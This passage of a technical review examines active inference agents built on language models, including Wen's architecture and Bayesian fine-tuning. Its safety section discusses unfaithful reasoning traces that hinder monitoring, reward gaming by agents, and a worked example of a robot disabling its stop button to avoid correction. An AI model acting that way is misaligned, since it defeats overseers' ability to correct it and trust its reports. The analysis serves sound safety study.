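As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the right concept. A prompt made of separate examples doesn't look like an ordinary document, but they prove that the prediction still becomes the best possible one if each example carries enough evidence to outweigh this difference. The proof assumes that the network has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly.

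They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy and a 16-layer one reached 85%. Learning from examples failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from the training text. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, although an ideal Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would ignore their order.

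Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the account on real language models. Their test relies on the fact that a Bayesian model's predictions don't change, on average, when it updates on data it generated itself. Suppose that 7 of 10 patients recover. A Bayesian model that initially treats all recovery rates as equally likely gives the next patient a 66.7% chance of recovery. If it generates an eleventh patient from that prediction, its estimate rises to 69.2% after a recovery and falls to 61.5% after a failure. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these estimates average 66.7%. If they were 75% and 60% instead, they would average 70%, so the model's estimate would rise on average without any new evidence.

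Falck and colleagues gave each model a series of coin-flip results, numbers from a bell curve, or short statements about symptoms and disease. They had it continue the series and checked whether its later predictions drifted. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated by the model, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. Failures were more common with 100 generated flips. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 failed under other settings. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on symptoms, and both failed.

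They also measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more coin flips. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but their test supports a narrower conclusion because it assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. That is true of coin flips, but language models learn from text, where order nearly always matters. A model that allows for trends could make predictions that drift in this test while still following Bayes' rule under its own assumptions. Xie and colleagues' theory is about ordered text, so the results don't strictly contradict it. Researchers have continued to use the Bayesian account, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of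 In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to large models. For choosing questions, it matters little whether a model is Bayesian with unsuitable assumptions or not Bayesian at all, because its estimates of information gain will be wrong in both cases.

### Recent models and explicit probabilities

The models in those tests are several generations old, and newer ones can reason at length before they answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimate a probability from data, and how well they then act on that estimate, in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

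A model can make a bad decision because its belief is wrong or because it misuses its belief. Suppose that a treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 25%, and the chance given the evidence is 20%. A model that estimates 30% and recommends treatment has the wrong belief, while one that estimates 20% and still recommends treatment has the right belief but misuses it. In active inference terms, the first error is in the agent's beliefs about hidden states, and the second is in how it combines those beliefs with its preferences.

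Each problem showed the model a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked about a new case. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and the Gemini and Claude models at high effort made no errors of either kind. Errors appeared at three features and grew at five, and most were errors of belief. Some may reflect a reasonable disagreement about the task. The correct answers depended only on how many features were present, and the models' measured errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored them against a rule that depended on which features were present.

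Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made large errors in using its beliefs, even on the simplest problems. When Sun and colleagues gave it the correct probabilities, it chose the action those probabilities implied only 87% to 90% of the time. This fits the result in Twenty Questions, where the formula chose better questions than the language model did from the same material. Both results support having the model supply probabilities and an ordinary program make the decisions. But BED-LLM reads the probability of an answer from the model's output without reasoning, and a model that calculates well when it can reason first may be unreliable when used that way.

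### Training a model to update like a Bayesian

Developers could also train the language model to hold better beliefs. Qiu and colleagues did so with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026). In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The user gives each of four features (departure time, duration, stops and price) one of five weights, which makes 625 possible sets of preferences. A small program can apply Bayes' rule to all of them and recommend the flight that looks best on the evidence so far.

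They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on this program's recommendations and another on the flights users actually wanted. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), including Qiu, tested these models again in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The copy of Gemma-2 9B trained on the program's recommendations agreed with an ideal Bayesian 84% of the time. The copy trained on the flights users wanted agreed 69% of the time, and the original model about a third of the time, which is chance. The measure favours the first copy because it counts agreement with the program that copy was trained to imitate.

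A model learns better from the program's recommendations than from the user's actual choices, even though the program is sometimes wrong. This is probably because the recommendations depend only on the evidence, so the model can learn from them how to use it. After one round the evidence fits many sets of preferences, so the user's choice depends partly on facts that nobody could have inferred.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked inside the networks, which bears on Tschantz's objection that a system can output probabilities without having beliefs. From the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained copy, they could read off an estimate of the user's preferences close to the one Bayes' rule gives. The estimate in the copy trained on answers was less accurate, and they found no sign of one in the original model. Altering the first copy's internal estimate changed its recommendations to some extent,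 although no single layer accounted for the effect. Moving that estimate into the copy trained on answers improved that copy's recommendations, but they were still worse than the first copy's. Training can therefore give a language model something that works partly like a belief about a hidden state. But copies with more accurate internal estimates on a given problem did not reliably make better choices on it, so the link between belief and choice is weaker than in an active inference agent.

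These models learned to use answers but did not choose the questions. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a model to do both. Their teacher is a small program that updates its beliefs by minimising variational free energy, then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. This makes it an active inference agent without preferences, though they call it Bayesian information seeking.

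They recorded the teacher on thousands of invented problems and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce its questions, and in one version also to write down its beliefs before each step. The tasks were to work out three hidden logic circuits, to recommend a film after ten comparisons, and to guess a word from coloured feedback on each letter. These are the results for the version that writes down its beliefs:

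| Task and measure | Original model | Trained model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: share of problems fully solved | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Film: normalised rank of the recommendation (0 is best) | 0.496 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Word: average number of attempts | 31.97 | 3.37 | 2.29 |

Writing down beliefs made little difference for the circuits, where the answers to the questions give most of the solution. A model trained on the questions alone solved 92% of the circuits. For films, models trained on the questions alone gathered plenty of information but often failed to turn it into a good recommendation. How the teacher chose its questions mattered more than how exact its beliefs were. Students of the teacher that maximised information gain did better than students of an otherwise identical teacher that asked random questions. A 70-billion-parameter language model was a clearly worse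 teacher than the small program.

The trained model learned by imitation to ask informative questions, which counts against Friston and colleagues' claim about curiosity. But when Li and colleagues left one task out of the training and tested the model on it, neither the way of asking nor the underlying criterion transferred much. The model had learned which questions are informative about circuits, films and words, and would need new training for a fourth subject. BED-LLM has to do its calculation at every turn, but it can be used on any subject for which the language model can generate hypotheses.

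## Beliefs and plans held in natural language: Wen's proposal

BED-LLM takes probabilities from a language model and leaves the arithmetic to an ordinary program. Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, proposed in August 2025 that the language model could keep an active inference agent's whole generative model as ordinary sentences and compare plans in words too. Wen's *The Missing Reward* (2025) argues that AI agents need active inference, and Wen's *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) describes an architecture. Wen built no agent and ran no experiment for either paper.

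### The case against engineered rewards

*The Missing Reward* responds to "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They propose that agents learn from data that their own actions generate, over long streams of experience, with rewards that come from signals in the world instead of human judgements. Wen welcomes this but objects that somebody must still design the function that turns a raw signal into a reward, and that in Silver and Sutton's examples each user goal needs a different function. An agent that served people for years would constantly need new reward functions, so people would have to curate rewards instead of data.

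Wen attributes the difficulty to a "grounded-agency gap", meaning that current AI systems can't form, revise and pursue their own objectives as circumstances change. To close the gap, an agent would have to perceive its situation, revise its goals as users' needs change, and operate safely without constant human intervention.

Wen thinks engineered rewards don't give an agent these abilities. No sensor measures whether food is tasty or a move is safe, so laboratories build special equipment to supply the reward. Robots that learn this way perform short tasks with fixed goals, and engineers add safeguards that the reward leaves out, such as collision avoidance. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go through self-play, meaning games against itself. Self-play works there because the rules determine who has won, but nothing comparable determines whether an assistant has been helpful.

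The objection is strong against a separate handwritten reward for each task but weaker against rewards that can change. Wen cites research on how people's preferences drift as evidence that fixed rewards go out of date, but that research produced a training method for drifting preferences, so reward-based methods can adapt too. Silver and Sutton also want rewards that adapt under the user's guidance. Wen acknowledges the similarity but says that a person controls the adaptation in their scheme, while the agent controls it in Wen's. The argument therefore depends on where an active inference agent gets its preferences.

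### The language model infers and expected free energy decides

Wen, too, relies on a language model to supply a generative model that is too large to write by hand. *The Missing Reward* gives the resulting division of labour as pseudocode for one step:

1. The language model reads the new observation and the agent's previous beliefs, and writes updated beliefs.
2. For each candidate policy, it predicts the states and observations that would follow.
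3. The agent computes the expected information gain and the "preference alignment" (the pragmatic value) of each policy. Expected free energy is the negative of their sum.
4. The agent takes the first action of the policy with the lowest expected free energy.
5. If the prediction error exceeds a threshold, the agent adds examples to the language model's prompt.

The first step assumes that language models approximate Bayesian updating, which experiments only partly support. Wen accepts that the models still make serious reasoning errors and says the design is meant for better future models.

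It is less clear whether a program or the language model carries out steps 3 and 4. The pseudocode computes a number from a formula, but elsewhere the same paper describes the language model choosing the option with the lowest expected free energy "expressed in language". In the *Framework* paper, the language model ranks the policies by comparing them in words. Active inference determines the decision if a program computes the score from explicit probabilities. If the language model weighs the plans verbally, active inference supplies only an instruction to consider what each plan would reveal and how well it would satisfy the preferences. BED-LLM's results on Twenty Questions favour computing the score with a program, although the language models tested are now old.

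### A, B, C and D as sentences

The *Framework* paper takes its examples from the original ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The lab-assistant examples in the table come from *The Missing Reward*. The numbers in brackets are the confidence Wen attaches to a sentence.

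| Part | Puzzle solver | Lab assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A, observations | A grid with diagonal symmetry should have matching elements across the diagonal | The indicator is yellow when the pH is below 7.0 |
| B, transitions | "Rotate" turns a pattern 90 degrees clockwise and preserves its structure | A microlitre of strong base raises the pH of the buffer by 0.2 |
| C, preferences | Keep solutions simple, with 95% confidence, and satisfy every test case | No corrosive reagent should touch the bench or the researcher (0.95) |
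| D, initial beliefs | Most puzzles involve geometric changes that preserve the core pattern | The buffer has a pH of 7.4 (0.85) |

The language model drafts A and B and refines A from experience. D comes partly from the model's general knowledge and partly from a higher-level agent. C comes from the levels above, with human values at the top. Because all four are written as sentences, someone without training in active inference could write or correct them, which is an advantage over arrays.

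The sentences leave out some of the information in the arrays. The lab assistant's A specifies that the indicator is yellow below pH 7.0, but not how often it wrongly turns yellow at pH 7.4. The agent needs that figure to update its beliefs. VERSES's patent has the same gap when a user types that a test is "usually right". In Wen's design, the language model fills the gap each time it reasons, and may fill it differently each time.

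Wen also gives the agent four kinds of memory:

- Genetic memory is the language model itself. Replacing it creates a new generation of agents.
- Working memory is the prompt, where evidence accumulates during a task.
- Episodic memory is a searchable store of past observations, actions and outcomes.
- Procedural memory holds code, tools and prompt templates, which agents can share.

Most learning would therefore happen through notes and records, without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept a fuller record, which suggests that such memory can matter a great deal.

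The ARC puzzles are an odd test of this design because a puzzle doesn't change when the solver acts. The solver can gather new information only by examining the same grid differently. In Wen's example, an agent's image reader and grid-reading program disagree, so the agent runs another check to find out why. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which do change when the player acts, would test more of the architecture.

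### Preferences pass down and errors pass up

Wen arranges many such agents in a hierarchy, each behind its own Markov blanket. An agent receives raw observations or reports from the agents below it, attends first to those with the highest free energy, and reports its remaining errors upwards. Higher agents send preferences down, each with a precision that expresses how confident the higher agent is. The more precise a preference is, the less room it leaves the lower agent for judgement.

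An agent that has settled on a plan can carry it out, pass it to an agent it has worked with before, or advertise the task and recruit a new one. It tends to choose agents whose free energy has been low in the past. If every candidate has a high free energy, for example on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, the agent may spread the work among several to find out which can do it.

This record is a doubtful measure of competence. Free energy is low when observations are unsurprising, so an agent that has worked only on easy puzzles will have a better record than a more capable agent that has worked on hard ones. The agents also estimate their own free energy, which gives an overconfident agent an advantage.

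When an agent's expected free energy stops improving and it can no longer plan decisively, it creates specialist agents and divides its work among them. A general pattern solver might create one agent for symmetry, another for colour and a third for combining shapes. When variational free energy stops falling, which indicates persistent prediction errors, a higher agent creates new agents with different initial beliefs and preferences. For example, if the earlier agent believed that transformations always preserve the number of objects, a new one might believe that some transformations merge or split objects.

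New beliefs are a sensible response to persistent prediction errors. New preferences are harder to justify, because the preference term, C, does not appear in Wen's formula for variational free energy. Changing an agent's preferences doesn't correct a false belief, though it may steer the agent away from situations that would reveal the error.

### The lab assistant

Wen's main example is a robot that prepares an enzyme assay, a test of how fast an enzyme works. The robot has three levels: an executive controller, a task planner and a layer that handles vision and movement. It expects a pH of 7.4, but its camera shows a yellow indicator, which means the solution is acidic. Its free energy rises from 0.5 to 3.2, and it concludes with 94% confidence that the pH is below 7.0. The planner then scores four policies.

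| Policy | Information gain | Preference alignment | Risk | Wen's score | Score from Wen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the pH, then add base carefully | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −1.85 |
| Ask a human for help | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.40 |
| Add 10 microlitres of base at once | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.80 |
| Discard the sample and start again | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.60 |

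The robot measures a pH of 6.2, and each microlitre of base should add 0.2, so it adds six microlitres. The indicator turns green, the pH is 7.38, and nothing has spilled. Adding ten microlitres at once would have taken the pH to about 8.2 and made the sample too alkaline.

This is a story with numbers that Wen chose, although Wen calls it an execution trace. The 94% follows from the other figures by Bayes' rule if the 15% of belief not placed on pH 7.4 is all on acid, and acid turns the indicator yellow 95% of the time. The free energy of 3.2 does not match the same figures, which give 3.92 before the robot changes its belief and 1.89 afterwards.

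The formula doesn't produce Wen's policy scores either, although it ranks the policies in the same order (last column). Wen's scores are evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.8, as if they were ranks. The preference alignments look like ratings out of one. They can't be the pragmatic values that the formula requires, since an expected log probability over a finite list of observations is never positive. Asking a human would score highest if its information gain were 0.96 instead of 0.5, which is plausible because a person who came to help might well measure the pH.

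Information gain is especially hard to estimate from sentences because it depends on how finely the agent divides up the hidden states. If the robot only distinguishes pH below 7.0 from pH at or above it, and is already 94% sure the pH is below, a perfect measurement has an expected gain of 0.23 nats. If it also distinguishes ten equally likely values below 7.0, the same measurement has an expected gain of 2.4 nats. Wen's descriptions of A, B, C and D don't specify which set of states the robot uses.

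The executive controller also learns quickly at the end of the story. After one acidic sample, it raises its estimate of how often this happens from 5% to 15%, which is reasonable only if the 5% was based on about eight or nine earlier assays.

### Two formulas that must agree

The *Framework* paper proposes a "sanity check and self-verification" to make verbal free energy trustworthy. Wen has the language model interpret an observation through both forms of variational free energy, complexity minus accuracy and divergence minus log evidence, and repeat the analysis until the two interpretations agree. The model does the same for plans, scoring them once by information gain and pragmatic value and once by ambiguity and risk.

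Both forms of variational free energy are the average of ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) over the agent's beliefs. One form splits the joint probability P(o, s) into the prior and the likelihood, and the other splits it into the posterior and the evidence. The two splits are equal by the rules of probability, so the formulas agree for any generative model and any belief, however bad.

In the example of the machine with one fault, suppose the test points to the pump and the undecided agent raises its belief in a pump fault to only 70%, when it should reach 90%. Its free energy is 0.082 + 0.765 = 0.847 when calculated from complexity and accuracy, and 0.154 + 0.693 = 0.847 when calculated from divergence and evidence. The two results match, so the check passes even though the agent has updated wrongly.

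A false model also passes. Suppose the agent is undecided and considers running the test, but believes the test is 99% reliable.

| Reliability in the agent's model | Expected cost minus information gain | Risk plus ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | 1.609 − 0.368 = 1.241 | 0.916 + 0.325 = 1.241 |
| 0.99 (wrong) | 1.609 − 0.637 = 0.972 | 0.916 + 0.056 = 0.972 |

Both formulas give 0.972 for the wrong agent, and you can't tell from either calculation that the right figure is 1.241. Their agreement shows that the language model has been consistent, but not that its estimate is right.

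Checking for consistency is still useful because language models are often inconsistent, which is why BED-LLM needs a fixed order for drawing candidates and answers. Wen's check compares much the same pair of orders, so it could reveal when a model contradicts itself. But it gives no reason to expect that repeated analysis will settle on the better of two conflicting estimates. A language model that can see its first interpretation while writing the second may adjust the second to fit the first. If the two were written in separate contexts, their agreement would at least be evidence that the model is consistent.

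Another problem with the posterior-and-evidence formula is that the language model must estimate how far its belief is from the true posterior. This brings back the sum over hidden states that, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, free energy is arranged to avoid. If the model had the true posterior, it could adopt it and the divergence would be zero. Dutta and colleagues also write free energy in both forms, but in their experiments a program can calculate the exact posterior.

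Translation into words can also change what a term means. Wen tells the language model to read complexity as the computational budget it has spent. In the mathematics, complexity depends only on how far the belief has moved from the prior, however much reasoning the agent did. Wen also claims that minimising expected free energy makes an agent weigh each action against the energy it uses, but the formula has no term for energy use, which is why Dutta and colleagues add one. If the language model works with the altered meanings, the two interpretations no longer have to agree, and making them agree would not recover free energy.

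Comparing a model with the world reveals its errors. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) points out that an agent with a wrong generative model cannot reduce its free energy to a satisfactory level and needs a better model. The agent that didn't know about the blown fuse had this problem. Wen's rule that persistent prediction errors should produce new agents is therefore a better safeguard than the two formulas, provided the agents measure those errors against real observations.

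### Whether preferences differ from rewards

Wen says that an active inference agent needs no reward engineering because its preferences are part of its own model. For contrast, *The Missing Reward* gives the lab task to an agent rewarded only for completing the assay efficiently. This agent may pour in concentrated base too quickly and splash it. Wen objects that engineers would have to foresee and penalize each hazard, such as chemical spills. But the active inference agent avoids spills because a person wrote "No corrosive reagents should contact bench or researcher" into its preferences. The comparison gives the active inference agent a full list of what matters and the reward-driven agent a single instruction.

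Preferences and rewards are also easy to convert into each other. If we take the logarithm of each preference probability as a reward, a policy's expected reward is its pragmatic value. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the preferences used earlier for the faulty machine are equivalent to a reward of 4.08 for a repaired machine, 3.00 for either test reading and 0 for a machine that is still broken.

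Active inference differs from plain reward maximisation because its score also includes information gain. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) compares it with a version of expected utility, the standard economic account of choice, that penalises information processing. The two lead to the same behaviour when the agent can fully observe the state of the world. When it can't, their information-seeking terms still match, but their goal terms differ. Dutta and colleagues, drawing on Millidge's work, also see the main difference in how goals enter the model. Under either approach, somebody still has to choose the goals.

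The strongest defence of Wen's position is that agents can learn their preferences. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, point out that reward functions are hard to specify even for a thermostat, since turning on the heating is good in winter and bad in summer. An active inference agent with vague preferences, or none, can learn a distribution over preferred outcomes from its interactions. However, an agent that learns to prefer what it usually encounters might come to prefer acidic samples in a laboratory where most samples turn acidic. Some preferences must stay fixed to prevent this, so Wen starts the system with safety constraints that it can't change.

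In practice, researchers usually supply C. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes a prior distribution over goal states or observations as the normal way to give an agent its targets. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) treats observations with higher prior probability as more rewarding, and its experiments assume the agent already knows C.

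Wen's proposal still requires engineering, as the weights on the lab assistant's preferences show. The assistant should avoid spills (0.95), keep the enzyme's activity above 90% (0.90), finish within 30 minutes (0.85), waste little reagent (0.80) and keep a detailed log (0.75). Wen doesn't say how to combine these weights into one distribution. The simplest way is to treat each as the probability of a separate yes-or-no outcome. The penalty for a spill is then ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 nats, compared with 1.73 for missing the deadline and 1.39 for wasting reagent. The agent would accept a guaranteed spill to avoid being both late and wasteful, which together carry a penalty of 3.12. The weight on avoiding spills would have to exceed 0.998 to outweigh the other four preferences combined. Somebody has to notice this and change the number, which is the kind of adjustment Wen wants to eliminate.

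Rules are easier to specify as sentences, because a language model can apply "no corrosive reagents" to a chemical that the rule's writer never considered. This benefit comes from the language model and doesn't depend on active inference, since a language model can also produce a reward by scoring outcomes against a written rule.

The lab assistant also fails to close the grounded-agency gap as Wen defines it, because it never revises its own objectives. In the trace, it updates its beliefs about the sample, the indicator and the effect of the base, but its five preferences stay the same throughout.

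### Later systems

Nobody appears to have published a test of Wen's whole architecture, or of a language model that estimates free energy in words and checks itself with two formulas. The nearest system is PUMA, the counselling chatbot in *Know You Before You Speak*. It uses language models with fixed prompts to maintain a belief about the client, predict the client's response, and choose its next move by expected free energy. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether the models calculate expected free energy from explicit probabilities or judge it from a description.

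PUMA uses motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Its hidden state is the client's readiness to change, which has three stages: not considering it, considering it, and preparing for it. PUMA and several other chatbots talked to simulated clients who all began at the first stage. With the language model Qwen3-8B, 75.9% of PUMA's clients reached preparation, compared with 52.0% for the best of the other chatbots. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.0% and 59.0%.

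When the researchers removed the choice by expected free energy, the figure fell from 75.9% to 62.1%. Removing either the belief about the client or the planner's predictions lowered it by the same amount. These percentages fit a group of 29 clients. If that was the group's size, each part of the system made a difference to four clients, which could easily be chance. PUMA's score also departs from the theory, because it measures the uncertainty that remains after an action, not how much the action reduced it. A reply that was certain to leave the client in a known stage would get the best possible score for information, although it would reveal nothing.

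The PUMA study compares the system's beliefs with an outside standard, which Wen's self-check can't do. People had labelled the client's stage at each turn of recorded counselling sessions. PUMA's belief matched the label in 68.9% of 427 turns, and a language model given only a long prompt matched it in 66.7%. No self-check would have caught PUMA's errors in the remaining three turns in ten if the system was consistently wrong.

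*Free-Energy-Driven LLM Agent for Modeling Information Exploration in Web Media* gives the language model a smaller role. Its agent, F-Explorer, models how people browse a social network, using a language model to represent the person's beliefs inside a cognitive model based on free energy. F-Explorer predicted the choices of participants in an earlier study better than a reproduction of the model it extends. Its beliefs also corresponded more closely to the opinions that participants reported at the start, though not to those they reported at the end.

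Researchers could test Wen's central step with Dutta and colleagues' benchmark. A program secretly picks one item from a table of 25 to 300, and the player asks about the items' attributes. The answers are always right, so the program can calculate the exact information gain of every question. With 100 items left, a question that splits them 50 to 50 is worth 0.693 nats, and one that splits them 10 to 90 is worth 0.325. Dutta and colleagues tested how well seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose questions. A language model could instead estimate the value of each question with both of Wen's formulas, in separate contexts, and the researchers could compare its estimates with the exact values. Agreement between the two formulas would be a useful check if estimates that agreed were also closer to the exact values.

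## Whether such agents would be safer

Wen presents the combination of active inference and language models as "inherently safer", and Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". These statements combine several claims: that people can read the agent's beliefs, that minimising surprise makes it cautious, that preferences avoid the faults of rewards, that curiosity does no harm, and that a hierarchy keeps every agent's goals in line with ours. Nobody appears to have tested any of these claims by comparing a hybrid agent with an ordinary language model agent on a measure of safety. The evidence consists of arguments, small worked examples, and experiments on language models alone.

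### Beliefs that people can read

Wen concedes that arrays don't make an agent transparent, because in a complex environment a large C array is as hard to read as a neural network's weights. Sentences are easier to read, so if an agent writes down what it believes and wants, a supervisor can object to a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out, without reconstructing the plan from the network's activations.

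The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar case for language model agents that keep their beliefs, goals and plans in text files. One of their examples is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents record what they observe and call GPT-3.5 to plan each day. A resident named Sam Moore wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day asking his neighbours for votes, and anyone can read his reasons in his file.

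They estimate what this is worth, starting from Joseph Carlsmith's figure of about 10% for the chance that artificial general intelligence, once it exists, leads to a catastrophe through loss of human control. Carlsmith's figure is a product of four probabilities:

- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that make them seek power
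- 0.4 that this grows until it permanently disempowers humanity
- 0.95 that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which lowers the total to 0.05%. Smaller cuts give 1.9%. They chose the sizes of the cuts by judgement, and the third cut depends directly on people being able to spot a power-seeking agent by reading its plans.

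That works only if the text records what drives the agent. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic paper, tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evidently used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 39%. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

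Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered an earlier result of this kind, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote plausible justifications for answers that a bias in the prompt had caused. They replied that GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried it, but Anthropic found omissions in newer models, so this is no longer reassuring. They also replied that an agent's prompts would not contain such biases. That assumes the designers control everything the agent reads, but an agent that opens web pages and emails reads text they don't control. Finally, they argued that the language model has no reason to mislead anyone, since nobody tells it that its outputs steer an agent. But developers now train models to act as agents, and the models in OpenAI's metagaming study sometimes reasoned about who might be checking their work.

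The claim holds up better when a program makes the decision. In BED-LLM, the program selects the question using the same probabilities that a reader can inspect. The reader still can't see why the language model supplied those probabilities, but can see that the choice was based on them. In Wen's design, the language model both writes the sentences and interprets them, so a sentence could describe a belief that plays no part in the decision. A supervisor could check by changing one sentence, such as the one defining a yellow indicator, and seeing whether the plan changes to match.

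### Whether avoiding surprise makes an agent cautious

Wen sees the drive to minimise surprise as a natural form of risk aversion, because the agent tries to keep its world stable and predictable.

A long-standing objection to active inference is that an agent driven only to minimize surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it. Animals don't do this. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal that expects to eat, keep warm and see its surroundings would find the dark room very surprising, so its preferences would lead it to avoid the room.

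The reply succeeds, but the agent's preferences then determine what it does to avoid surprise. Suppose the agent with the faulty machine can also leave it alone. With the earlier preferences, leaving it alone scores 4.605, much worse than the 1.241 for running the test. But suppose the agent learned its preferences in a workshop where most machines stay broken, so that it gives "still broken" a probability of 0.8, "fixed" 0.1 and each test reading 0.05. Leaving the machine alone then scores 0.223, repairing the pump 0.570 and testing 2.628, so the agent does nothing, which is its equivalent of staying in the dark room.

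Some preferences make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.98 to "goal reached", 0.01 to "no change" and 0.01 to "disaster". Doing nothing carries an expected penalty of 4.605 nats. A plan with a 99% chance of disaster and a 1% chance of reaching the goal has a lower expected penalty, 4.559 nats, so the agent chooses the plan even without counting anything it might learn.

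Da Costa and colleagues argue that minimising expected free energy by itself makes an agent averse to risk. In their example, an agent in a T-shaped maze gains $1,000 for each step it spends in one arm and loses $1,000 for each step in the other. It has two moves and doesn't know which arm is which. It can visit a cue that reveals the answer and then collect $1,000 for certain, or it can try an arm at once, which also reveals the answer but leaves it with either $2,000 or nothing. According to the paper, an active inference agent visits the cue, while an agent that maximises reward plus information gain is indifferent between the cue and the arms.

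Under the paper's stated preferences, however, expected free energy also gives both moves the same score. It averages the log preferences, and an even chance of plus or minus 1,000 averages to zero, the same value as the cue's location. Both moves also remove the same 0.693 nats of uncertainty. The agent will favour the cue only if a designer makes losing $1,000 count for slightly more than winning it.

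Da Costa and colleagues show that the same adjustment works for reward. If the reward for the loss is −1,001 instead of −1,000, and the reward for staying in the middle is −1, a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as they say the active inference agent does. They object that nothing justifies −1,001 over −1,005, and that tuning rewards by hand is impractical in complex environments. Both objections apply equally to the numbers in a C array.

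Wen also expects the drive to minimise surprise to make agents accept correction. But an agent can remove a surprise either by changing its beliefs or by changing the world, as the simulated finger in Pezzulo and colleagues' preprint did when it moved to match the preferred angle. Suppose a robot gives "working undisturbed" a probability of 0.9 and "a person stops me" 0.1, and that it can disable its stop button. If it disables the button, it will work undisturbed but won't learn whether the person is satisfied with its work, which it would find out by leaving the button alone.

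| Chance, in the robot's view, that the person will stop it | G if it leaves the button alone | G if it disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.017 | 0.105 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 0.105 |

The robot leaves the button working while it expects no one to press it. Once it estimates the chance of being stopped at more than about 26%, it disables the button, which is when the person has most reason to want a working button.

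Giving "a person stops me" a higher preferred probability creates a different problem. In this example, G is lowest when the chance of being stopped equals the preferred probability, so a robot with a preferred probability of 0.5 would minimise G by provoking people to stop it half the time. Minimising surprise doesn't solve the problem of correction, so the designer has to. These problems don't show that active inference agents resist correction more than other agents do.

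### Whether preferences avoid misspecified goals

Many reinforcement learning agents have maximised a reward in ways nobody intended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent flipped the red brick over instead. In a boat-racing game, another agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

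Their remedy is to state the goal in words. A capable language model can distinguish flipping a brick over from stacking it. It can also distinguish means from ends. One agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it didn't need when keys outnumbered chests, whereas a language model told to open the chests would identify the spare keys as useless. This is a good argument for giving goals in language, but it doesn't depend on active inference. Goals in language can also fail, since "try to win the race" doesn't specify whether the boat may ram its rivals.

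The equivalence result of Da Costa and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the strongest reason to doubt that preferences are safer than rewards. They showed that a reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions already behaves like an active inference agent with implicit preferences. Their main assumption is that the agent responds deterministically to its surroundings, provided we describe the surroundings in enough detail.

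Suppose the boat earns 20 points for circling in the lagoon and 10 for finishing the race. If we convert the points into preferences as in the previous section, circling becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as finishing. An active inference agent with these preferences, choosing between the two, will also circle. The boat that went wrong can therefore be described as an active inference agent, so being one doesn't make an agent safe.

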